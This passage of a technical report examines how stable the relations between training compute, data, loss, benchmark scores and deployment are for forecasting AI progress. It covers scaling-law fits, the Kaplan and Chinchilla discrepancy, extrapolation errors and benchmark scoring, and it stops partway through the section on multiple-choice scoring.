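# Extrapolating AI progress: how stable are the relations between training compute, data, benchmark scores and deployment?

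## What is being extrapolated, and what stability means

Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress are extrapolations. A forecaster fits a relation to past AI systems and assumes that it will also hold for future ones. These systems are mostly large language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of a text and then train further to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks with software tools. Larger training runs have tended to produce better predictors, better predictors have tended to score higher on tests, and higher-scoring models have tended to bring in more revenue. A forecaster could therefore use chip orders in 2026 to estimate revenue in 2028, but the reliability of that estimate depends on how stable each relation is.

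### From computation to revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. Laboratories seldom publish this number for their newest models, so current figures are usually outsiders' estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) contrasts runs of $10^{21}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the larger figure is about right for the biggest runs of 2023 and 2024. Training data is counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens to train V3, now an old model. AfterQuery's *What Happens During Model Pre-Training* puts that at roughly 11 trillion words. Laboratories split text into tokens in different ways, so their token counts are not directly comparable.

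Compute and data first show their effect in the loss, a model's average error in predicting text that the developer kept out of training. For a held-out text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The same quantity also goes by the name log-perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce new results in mathematics, all on OpenAI's internal code. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) went from 37% to 47%. That looks like a small gain for so large a change in what the models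 can do, and nothing in the formula says which abilities should arrive at which value.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A single benchmark stops being informative once models score close to full marks, often within a year or two, so long-run forecasts rely on measures that combine many tasks. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimates that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

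Deployment metrics measure AI in use, including revenue, users, adoption by firms, success on real work, and productivity. For example, *AI #190*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion.

Put in order, the quantities form a chain:

training compute and data → loss → benchmark scores → deployment metrics

Some links in this chain are tighter than others, and outside factors affect all of them. Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capability without lowering the loss. OpenAI's history seems to support this. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the company's chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress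 over those years came almost entirely from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. He also relays a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, so the apparent lack of improvement in loss could partly be an artefact. Still, the models of 2025 could do a great deal that GPT-4 could not, and a forecaster looking only at loss would have missed much of that progress.

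The last relation, between capability and deployment, is looser still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap surely comes from how the survey framed its questions. But the second question also covers economic deployment, which the respondents evidently did not expect to follow quickly from capability.

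### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on 41 benchmarks, with more credit for doing well on the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

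A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, 50% unless stated otherwise. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. To estimate the horizon, the evaluation organisation METR times experts on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

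Neither number measures how good a model is at everything. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for vision-dependent computer use than for software, and error bars of about a factor of two in each direction even within the original kind of task. Two composite measures can also disagree about the same pair of models because they weight different tests. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November 2026 but trailed it by three points on an index from another firm, Artificial Analysis.

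### One recipe, or the passing of time

Two kinds of chart look similar but support very different forecasts. One plots models from a single family against compute. These models share a training recipe (architecture, data mix, optimizer and post-training) and differ only in scale. The other chart shows the best model available at each date, with time on the horizontal axis.

Ho and colleagues connect the two with a simple equation. On the raw scale that underlies the ECI, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, they write a model's capability as

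$$C = k\ln F + b,$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the return to scale within a recipe and $b$ is the quality of the recipe itself. They estimate $k$ from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which came in four sizes, and get 0.168 on average. Ten times the compute is then worth about 0.39 units. At that rate, scaling up GPT-4's recipe to GPT-5's score would have taken some 500 times the compute, or anything from 190 to over 6,000 times if one uses the highest or the lowest of the three family estimates instead of the average. The spread is a fair warning about how little three families can pin down.

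The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. This rate is the growth of compute multiplied by $k$, plus the yearly improvement in $b$, so it is not another estimate of $k$. Ho and colleagues put the improvement in $b$ at about 0.30 a year. The remaining 0.25 would correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which depends on budgets, chip supply and investors' expectations.

Suppose spending stalls and compute stops growing. Even if $k$ stayed the same and $b$ kept improving at the same rate, the trend over time would slow from 0.55 units a year to about 0.30. It might slow further, because research on better recipes also uses compute. Ho and colleagues give a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 for a year at fixed compute. Someone forecasting from the first chart could keep the equation and put in the new path of compute, but the trend in the second chart would have broken.

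The calendar trend is what economists call a reduced-form relation, a fitted association that does not separate the causes behind it. It is still useful because we can extrapolate it without guessing next year's compute or algorithms, and it forecasts well as long as its ingredients keep growing in the same proportions. But we can't use it to predict when they will stop doing so. The relation within a recipe comes closer to isolating a cause, but it covers only models built that way.

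### Constancy of parameters

Take the simplest case, a straight line against time:

$$y_t = a + s\,t + e_t,$$

with level $a$, slope $s$ and a random error $e_t$ for each model. The relation is stable if $a$ and $s$ have the same values over the period of the forecast as over the period of the fit. A structural break is a lasting change in either of them. One model that lands far above the line and is followed by others back on it is noise. Nor does a close fit to past data establish stability, because the fit concerns only the years already in the sample.

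Suppose an index stands at 150 today and has been rising by 14 points a year. It could jump by 5 points straight after the forecast and then continue at the old pace, which is a level shift. Or it could slow to 6 points a year without any jump. These slopes match Epoch AI's figures for the ECI, which are 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) and 6 for models without that training.

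| Years ahead | Forecast | After a level shift of +5 | Error | After a slowdown to 6 a year | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 157 | 162 | +5 | 153 | −4 |
| 1 | 164 | 169 | +5 | 156 | −8 |
| 2 | 178 | 183 | +5 | 162 | −16 |
| 3 | 192 | 197 | +5 | 168 | −24 |

The level shift produces the same 5-point error at every forecast horizon, while the slope change adds 8 points of error for every year after it occurs. In general, if the slope changes by $\Delta s$ at time $\tau$ after the forecast, the error at time $h$ is $\Delta s\,(h-\tau)$. For about the first seven months, the slope change produces a smaller error than the level shift and is easy to miss in noisy data. After three years, its error is almost five times as large.

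The errors look even larger in other units. If every 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the 24-point miss after the slowdown means a horizon about 28 times shorter than forecast, while the level shift means one twice as long. The contrast is similar for dates, which forecasters often want. The index reaches 192 in three years under the forecast, about four months earlier after the level shift, and in seven years after the slowdown.

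Forecast error grows with distance even without a break in the trend, because the slope is only an estimate. Ho and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which over three years widens to a range of 1.35 to 2.0 units. But that interval holds only if the slope is constant, so a forecaster who reports it as the whole uncertainty is implicitly claiming that the slope is stable.

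### Four kinds of failure

An extrapolation can fail for largely unrelated reasons that may all look like the same bend on a chart.

The measure may have changed. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53, some of them with new estimates of how long the task takes a human. Such a revision can change a model's time horizon even though the model is the same. The ECI has a milder version of this problem because Epoch AI fits all scores jointly, so new results can slightly move an old model's score even without new data on that model. A forecaster who joins numbers from two editions may therefore find a break in the trend that comes only from the change in measurement.

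The parameters may have changed. When Ho and colleagues allowed the frontier's slope to change once, the best-fitting date was April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Extrapolating a line fitted in September 2024 would have somewhat underestimated the frontier over the following year, probably because reasoning models spread so fast. Their own forecast to 2028 uses a single slope of 0.55, so a reader who accepts the break would expect faster progress than they forecast. Judging how strongly the data support a break requires formal tests.

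Parameters may also shift because a policy has altered behaviour. Pachocki proposes in his essay that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which none of them would cross until their ability to monitor AI systems had reached an agreed milestone. If they did, loss would stop falling near the limit, as intended. Developers would then have a strong reason to put more effort into post-training, which would raise the benchmark score that goes with a given loss. The old relation between loss and benchmark scores could fail because it came from years in which nobody limited the loss. Economists discuss this problem, in which parameters shift because people respond to a new rule, as the Lucas critique.

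A forecast may also fail because it altered the outcome, which Sarma and colleagues list among the limitations of current methods for forecasting advanced AI. Pachocki's essay could become an example. He extrapolates that further "transformative capabilities" will come as log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70, and he offers this as a reason for developers to agree on limits first. If they heed him, they will reach the window later than the trend implies, or stay out of it. The essay could also lead developers to reach it sooner. He concedes that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and a competitor that finds itself behind may decide to spend more. In either case, the forecast could be wrong even if the trend in the past data was sound when he published it.

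## Predicting loss from compute and data

A laboratory can usually afford its largest training run only once, so it has to decide beforehand how big the model should be and how much text to train it on. To decide, it trains many small models, fits a curve to their losses and extrapolates to the large one. The relation between loss, compute and data is the best studied of those in this report, and in favourable conditions the forecasts are very accurate. The curve's constants are less certain. Researchers have derived different values from the same runs, and each set of values is specific to one training recipe and one body of text.

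### Fitting the curve

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 of these small models, or pilot runs. The models had between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and they trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team then fitted a formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

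Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict the next word with certainty. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from using a finite model, and $B/D^{\beta}$ the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Both of these terms are power laws, so each shrinks by a fixed fraction every time its input doubles. With $\alpha = 0.34$, doubling the parameters reduces $A/N^{\alpha}$ by about 21% and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

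Compute affects the predicted loss through the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of training tokens, $D$. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so $C \approx 6ND$, and a laboratory with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text.

The team estimated the five constants by minimising the differences between the logarithms of predicted and measured loss. They used the Huber loss, which squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few failed runs would not distort the fit. No formula gives the best constants directly, so a computer has to improve a first guess step by step, and it can settle on values that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to start from many guesses and keep the best result. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure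 in *Chinchilla Scaling*, starting from a grid of 4,500 guesses.

A forecaster can test the curve by leaving out some larger runs, predicting their losses from the smaller ones and comparing the predictions with the actual losses. Larger pilot runs make prediction easier because they are closer to the target, but Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) point out in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that several small runs can be more useful than one large run because they reduce noise. The paper also finds that one can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. Stopping there would save a lot of compute, although losses from unfinished runs may have contributed to the best-known error in this field.

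### Two rules for dividing compute

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their scaling laws for language models in 2020. Their formula has no floor:

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

$N_c$ and $D_c$ are fitted constants. *The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) reports exponents of about 0.075 for $\alpha_N$ and 0.095 for $\alpha_D$. The practical advice from this work was to spend extra compute mostly on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

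Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, which for ten times the compute means a little over three times as much of each. We can see where such a rule comes from by minimising their formula for a fixed budget. If $6ND=C$, then raising $N$ by one percent lowers $D$ by about one percent. At the best split, the reduction in the size term exactly offsets the increase in the data term:

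$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\quad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

If the optimal model size, $N_{\text{opt}}$, and the optimal amount of data scale with compute by the same exponent, they grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's exponent for $N_{\text{opt}}$ was 0.73. Hoffmann's team got 0.46 from the fitted loss formula, 0.50 from the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, and 0.49 from finding the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine fixed compute budgets. When compute increases a thousandfold, the optimal model becomes 155 times as large with an exponent of 0.73, but 32 times as large with an exponent of 0.50.

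To test their rule, the team used Gopher's compute budget to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. This model, Chinchilla, predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. The comparison was not a perfect test of the rule, because the team had also changed the optimizer, the data mix and how text was split into tokens. They also had only these two runs at large scale. Still, Chinchilla clearly beat a model four times its size. The rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work.

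Hoffmann and colleagues said Kaplan's result was so far from theirs because of the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to a model at each training step. Developers reduce this rate over the course of a run, and Kaplan's team had planned the same reduction for every model. The loss halfway through such a run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, which makes training on less text look worse than it is. Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and many had under 100 million parameters.

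Later work found a more mundane cause for the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers the model can process. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, simulated the Chinchilla study at Kaplan's small scale without counting these parameters, and got exponents close to Kaplan's. The embedding table's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) lists a set of models in which Kaplan's count omits 93.5% of the smallest model's 5.2 million parameters but only 8.4% of the largest model's 902 million.

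This biases the exponent upward. Between the smallest and the largest of these models, the full count grows 174-fold, while Kaplan's count grows about 2,500-fold. If the ideal amount of text grows in proportion to the full count, the true exponent is 0.50. Someone who uses Kaplan's count for both size and compute would then measure about 0.60 over the whole range, and about 0.66 for models of up to 57 million parameters, which is more than half of the way from 0.50 to 0.73.

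According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the operations in the model's last layer, the warmup (the opening phase, when the learning rate rises) and optimizer settings that should change with scale. The planned reduction of the learning rate is not on this list, so it may have mattered less than Hoffmann's team believed.

The relation between compute and loss at the frontier changed once developers followed the new rule, although nothing about language models had changed between 2020 and 2022 to produce that rule. While developers kept to 300 billion training tokens, the data term limited progress. With the refitted constants given below, no model trained on that much data could get under a loss of about 1.95, whatever its size. A forecaster who had fitted loss to compute on the models of those years would have underestimated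 the improvement in later models.

### One set of runs, two sets of constants

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have Hoffmann's measurements, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart. The position of each dot gave size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They dropped five outliers with very little text per parameter and fitted the formula again. The original fit, with the unrounded constants that survive in the source files of the paper, is

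$$L=1.6934+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}},$$

and their own is

$$L=1.8172+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}.$$

Most of the difference comes from a software mistake. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the search for the best constants stopped early. The team has since confirmed this. The same mistake made the error bars far too narrow. The interval for the model-size exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's paper also rounds $\beta$ to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

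The refit also cleared up an old inconsistency. With the original constants, the formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, although the same team's other two methods pointed to about 20 and they had trained Chinchilla accordingly. The new constants give about 20 as well. So the rule for dividing compute came through the correction well, and what changed was the forecast of the loss itself:

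| Parameters and tokens | Original fit (unrounded) | Besiroglu and colleagues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | under 0.001 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 | 0.080 |
| 7 trillion, 140 trillion | 1.750 | 1.848 | 0.098 |

In the first row, well inside the range of the pilot runs, the two fits are practically identical. They get there in different ways, since the original has a lower floor and makes up for it with a larger data term. Only at larger scales, where the data term has shrunk, does the difference between the floors come out. At Chinchilla's size the gap is 0.053, and a tenfold increase in both inputs, which takes a hundred times the compute, widens it by half. (With the rounded constants from the paper, the original forecasts come to 1.94 and 1.81, and the gap appears to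 double.)

The fits disagree in the third row, where the original fit's forecast of 1.806 is below the refitted floor of 1.817. If the refitted constants were exact, no amount of compute could reduce the loss to 1.806. But Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their floor at 0.03, so the data can't settle whether 1.806 is attainable. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher doesn't help to choose between the fits, because both correctly predict a lower loss for Chinchilla, the original by 0.05 and the refit by 0.03.

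Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found much the same problem in four sets of pilot runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the runs for Meta's Llama 3, so a single software error doesn't explain all of it. For each set, they ran the standard procedure and then searched for other constants that fit the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the resulting curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of between 14 and 146.

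Part of that spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits missed the best possible match by 2% to 180%. A better search doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves, both provably within 1% of the best match, whose compute requirements differed 75-fold when extrapolated the same distance. A published scaling law is usually one curve from such a family, and the choice of curve may depend on something as incidental as the grid of starting points.

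### Error and distance

Why should small disagreements among the pilot runs grow so much? Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the basic mechanism. Write the forecast as a function of compute alone,

$$\widehat{L}(C)=\widehat{L}_{\infty}+\widehat{A}_C\,C^{-\widehat{\alpha}_C},$$

where $\widehat{L}_{\infty}$ is the fitted floor. On logarithmic axes the excess over the floor is a straight line, and an error in its slope matters more the further one follows the line. If the exponent is wrong by $\delta$, the predicted excess is wrong by a factor of $(C_f/C_0)^{\delta}$, where $C_0$ is the compute of the largest pilot and $C_f$ that of the planned run. An exponent that is off by 0.02, the standard error Besiroglu and colleagues report for $\alpha$ and for $\beta$, gives an error in the excess of about 5% at ten times the compute, 10% at a hundred times and 15% at a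 thousand times.

So the error grows with the logarithm of the distance, which sounds manageable. Zhao and Ren's own illustration uses artificial runs, however, and assumes that the forecaster already knows the floor and has the right formula. In practice neither is certain. Videau and colleagues measured what happens with real runs, using two large grids of models. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to part of each grid and predicted the rest:

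| Runs to predict | Average error, first grid | Average error, second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Larger models | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| More text | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Far beyond the range in both | 2.5% | 5.2% |

Training cannot reduce most of the loss, so a small percentage error in the total is a large percentage error in the part that it can still reduce. With the refitted constants, a 1% error at Chinchilla's scale corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, and a 2.5% error to a factor of five to eight. The formula explained over 99% of the variation in loss within the fitted range on both grids, but this did not indicate how accurate it would be outside that range.

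Videau and colleagues argue that the formula itself is at fault. It adds the size term and the data term, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. In their measurements, growing both together brought more than the two separate gains. They therefore raise the sum to a power:

$$L(N,D)=\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}+E$$

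With $k=1$ this is Hoffmann's formula, while other values restore the kind of coupling in Kaplan's. On the two grids, $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45. The error far beyond the range fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on the second grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the first. The second grid's improvement rests on three runs. On the original Chinchilla measurements and on a set of code data, $k$ was much closer to one and the new formula did about as well as the old. Coupling therefore seems well supported for some recipes, but nobody has shown that it holds for all of them.

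The new formula also lowers the fitted loss floor $E$, from 0.45 to 0.03 on the first grid and from 1.75 to 1.14 on the second, even though the runs are the same. None of the models came near the point where the loss levels off, so we can't tell from the data whether there is a real floor or a term that is still falling very slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues describe $E$ as the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. That reasonably motivates the formula, but the fitted value depends too much on the rest of the formula to serve as an estimate of that entropy.

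The same uncertainty affects Coveney and Succi's more sceptical argument that the exponents are too small for further scaling to bring affordable improvements. Kaplan's exponent for compute was 0.05, and halving the loss at that rate takes about a million times the compute. But Kaplan's formula assumes that training could remove all of the loss. If most of the loss is irreducible, it is more useful to calculate the compute needed to halve the excess above that minimum, which is about 49 times as much with the refitted constants. That is still a large increase, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how a lower loss affects test scores, which we can't work out from the exponent alone.

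The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users will often prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it is cheaper to run. Such models lie away from the middle of the grid, and the additive formula makes its largest errors where model size and the amount of training text are most out of proportion.

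### Running out of new text

All of Hoffmann's pilot runs used less than one pass over the data, so every token was new to the model. Avoiding repeated data becomes hard at larger scales. The team projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Under their rule, the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues' figures imply, that number more than doubles every year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that the supply of web text grows much more slowly than compute.

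The obvious response is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues extended the formula to this case in 2023 by replacing $N$ and $D$ with effective numbers of parameters and tokens. Suppose a developer has only 350 billion tokens of text and trains a model of Chinchilla's size on them four times, which takes the same compute as the original run. The refitted formula would give a loss of 1.97 if repeated tokens were as good as new ones, and 2.02 if they were worth nothing. The effective token count places the forecast between these two values. A curve fitted only to compute would give 1.97 in both cases, because it doesn't take repetition into account.

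Repeating data can also raise the loss on new text. Kim and colleagues kept the text fixed and increased both the number of passes and the number of parameters, as earlier work had done. The models began to overfit, and beyond some point their loss on new text rose. Hoffmann's formula cannot reproduce this rise with any positive constants, because its predicted loss always falls when $N$ or $D$ grows. Extrapolating from it would therefore get both the size and the direction of the change wrong.

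Kim and colleagues then fixed the problem by increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. The best value was 30 times larger than standard practice, and with it the loss again fell as a power law in the number of parameters. This is encouraging for developers but less so for forecasters, because the constants from the old training recipe are of little use for predicting the new curve.

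Changes in the quality of text have a similar effect. Developers filter their data, remove duplicates and rewrite or generate text, and each of these can change both the loss floor and the exponents, sometimes in opposite directions. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a DeepSeek result that fewer tokens per parameter are optimal when the data is better. Hoffmann's team found that model size and the amount of text should grow at roughly the same rate on web pages and on computer code too. But in the fits by Videau and colleagues, as compute grows, the best number of tokens per parameter falls on one grid and rises on the other, so the rule for dividing compute between model size and data seems less general than it once did.

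Loss also depends on the text used for testing. Pachocki's figure of 0.76 for a recent OpenAI model is far below both floors fitted to the Chinchilla data, but the two are consistent because a floor applies only to the text and tokens it was fitted on. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* and argue that the clean trends on large mixed test sets average over kinds of text that behave differently. If loss falls faster on some kinds than on others, the slower ones make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the combined curve flattens even though the relation for each kind has not changed.

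### What has to stay fixed

The best evidence that the link between compute and loss can be stable comes from Marin, a group that publishes its models and their training code. Its Delphi models share one recipe for the architecture, the data mix and how the learning rate changes as runs get longer. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of these models, the group registered a forecast of the final loss before its largest run, which had 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and $10^{23}$ FLOP. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. At Chinchilla's scale, a 0.2% error in loss would correspond to a difference of only about 15% in compute.

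Mlodozeniec and Frei used the Delphi runs as one of their four sets and found widely different curves that matched them equally well. Marin's successful forecast is consistent with that finding. One such forecast, registered beforehand, shows that the group's method picked a good curve without hindsight, but not that the pilot runs ruled out the bad ones. Marin had also designed the recipe for training at the compute-optimal ratio of model size to training text, where forecasting is probably easier. When Videau and colleagues used runs with less compute to predict runs with more near that ratio, a simple power law fitted separately to each ratio was off by 0.8% on average, while Hoffmann's formula, fitted to all ratios at once, was off by 3.5%.

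The accuracy of an extrapolation therefore depends on more than its distance in compute. The 5.2% error on the second of Videau's grids arose at roughly ten times the compute of the grid's largest run, far less than Marin's 300 times. Before paying for the full run, a developer can test the curve by refitting it without the largest pilot runs and then predicting their results. Zhao and Ren recommend this together with repeated runs from different random starting points, which show how much of an error is noise. If the predictions are all too high or all too low, and the errors grow with scale, the curve's floor or slope is probably wrong and the error will be larger for a larger run.

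A laboratory that plans its next run with the same recipe and the same mix of text can pass this test and then reasonably trust the curve for runs with 10 to 100 times more compute. Forecasts of the frontier several years ahead can't rely on the curve in the same way, because the recipe will change in that time. Ho and colleagues estimate that better recipes account for more than half of the yearly rise in capability.

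## Predicting benchmark scores from loss or compute

Most people care less about a model's loss than about how it will score on tests of programming, mathematics or general knowledge. A common way to forecast a score is to predict a planned model's loss from its compute, then use a curve fitted to the losses and scores of existing models to convert that loss into a score.

The earliest attempts fitted scores directly to compute, which is simpler than predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that the results were often noisy. Using loss as an intermediate step removes some of the noise, because models with the same loss tend to get similar scores even when one is larger and the other has trained on more text.

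### Small errors on a steep curve

A score can't rise above 100%, and a model that knows nothing will still get about as many answers right as guessing would. Forecasters therefore often use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

$$y(L)=y_{\min}+\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $y$ is the score, $y_{\min}$ the score from guessing (25% with four possible answers), $y_{\max}$ the highest possible score, $L_0$ the loss at which a model is halfway between the two, and $k$ the steepness. If the predicted loss is wrong by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the predicted score is wrong by about

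$$k\,\varepsilon\,\frac{(y-y_{\min})(y_{\max}-y)}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}},$$

which is largest halfway up the curve and close to zero at the ends.

The table below uses an invented four-choice test with $L_0=1.95$ and $k=30$. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, getting from a tenth to nine tenths of the way up the score curve takes about a thousand times more compute, so the curve wouldn't look especially steep plotted against compute. When the predicted loss is too low, the predicted score is too high, and the table shows by how many percentage points. The loss errors come from Marin's registered forecast (0.2%) and from Hoffmann's formula on Videau's grids, inside the fitted range (0.8%) and far outside it (2.5% and 5.2%).

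| Predicted loss too low by | True score 30% | True score 62.5% | True score 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +0.6 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.8% | +2.8 | +8.6 | +1.7 |
| 2.5% | +13.6 | +23.4 | +3.7 |
| 5.2% | +42.4 | +34.1 | +4.7 |

An error of 0.8% is very good for a loss forecast, but halfway up the curve it produces an error of almost nine points in the predicted benchmark score. The largest error in the table is at the bottom of the curve, where the true score is close to chance but the forecast falls on the steep part.

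All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the curve, but in practice $L_0$ and $k$ also have to be estimated from smaller models. An error in $L_0$ changes the predicted score as much as an equal error in the loss. If the smaller models all score near 25%, their scores contain almost no information about either constant.

As with the loss formula, a close fit to existing data does not guarantee an accurate forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to versions of a model saved during its first 80,000 training steps, and used them to predict the model's scores after 1.4 million steps. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, every curve explained over 90% of the variation in the early scores. But the curve based on loss overshot the final score by about 9 percentage points, while one based on a task-specific measure that draws on expert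 solutions was off by 0.3 points. The loss-based forecast probably missed because loss is an average over all kinds of text, so its relation to any one task can change during training.

### What wrong answers do to a score

Knowing how much probability a model will give to every correct answer isn't enough to work out its score on a multiple-choice test. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. The models are now old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters, but the problem comes from how these tests convert probabilities into scores.

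The calculation of a multiple-choice score starts with the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. The next stage rescales the probabilities of the listed answers so that they add up to one. Finally, the model gets the mark if the correct answer has the highest probability of the four. Schaeffer and colleagues checked how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute at each stage. On ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. Only 40% did after the rescaling, and the correlations fell further at the final stage.

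A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 will be right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong answers (0.2 each), but wrong if a single wrong answer gets all of it. As compute grew, the models usually put more probability on both the correct and the wrong answers, presumably because they were learning what an answer to such a question looks like. But for any given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

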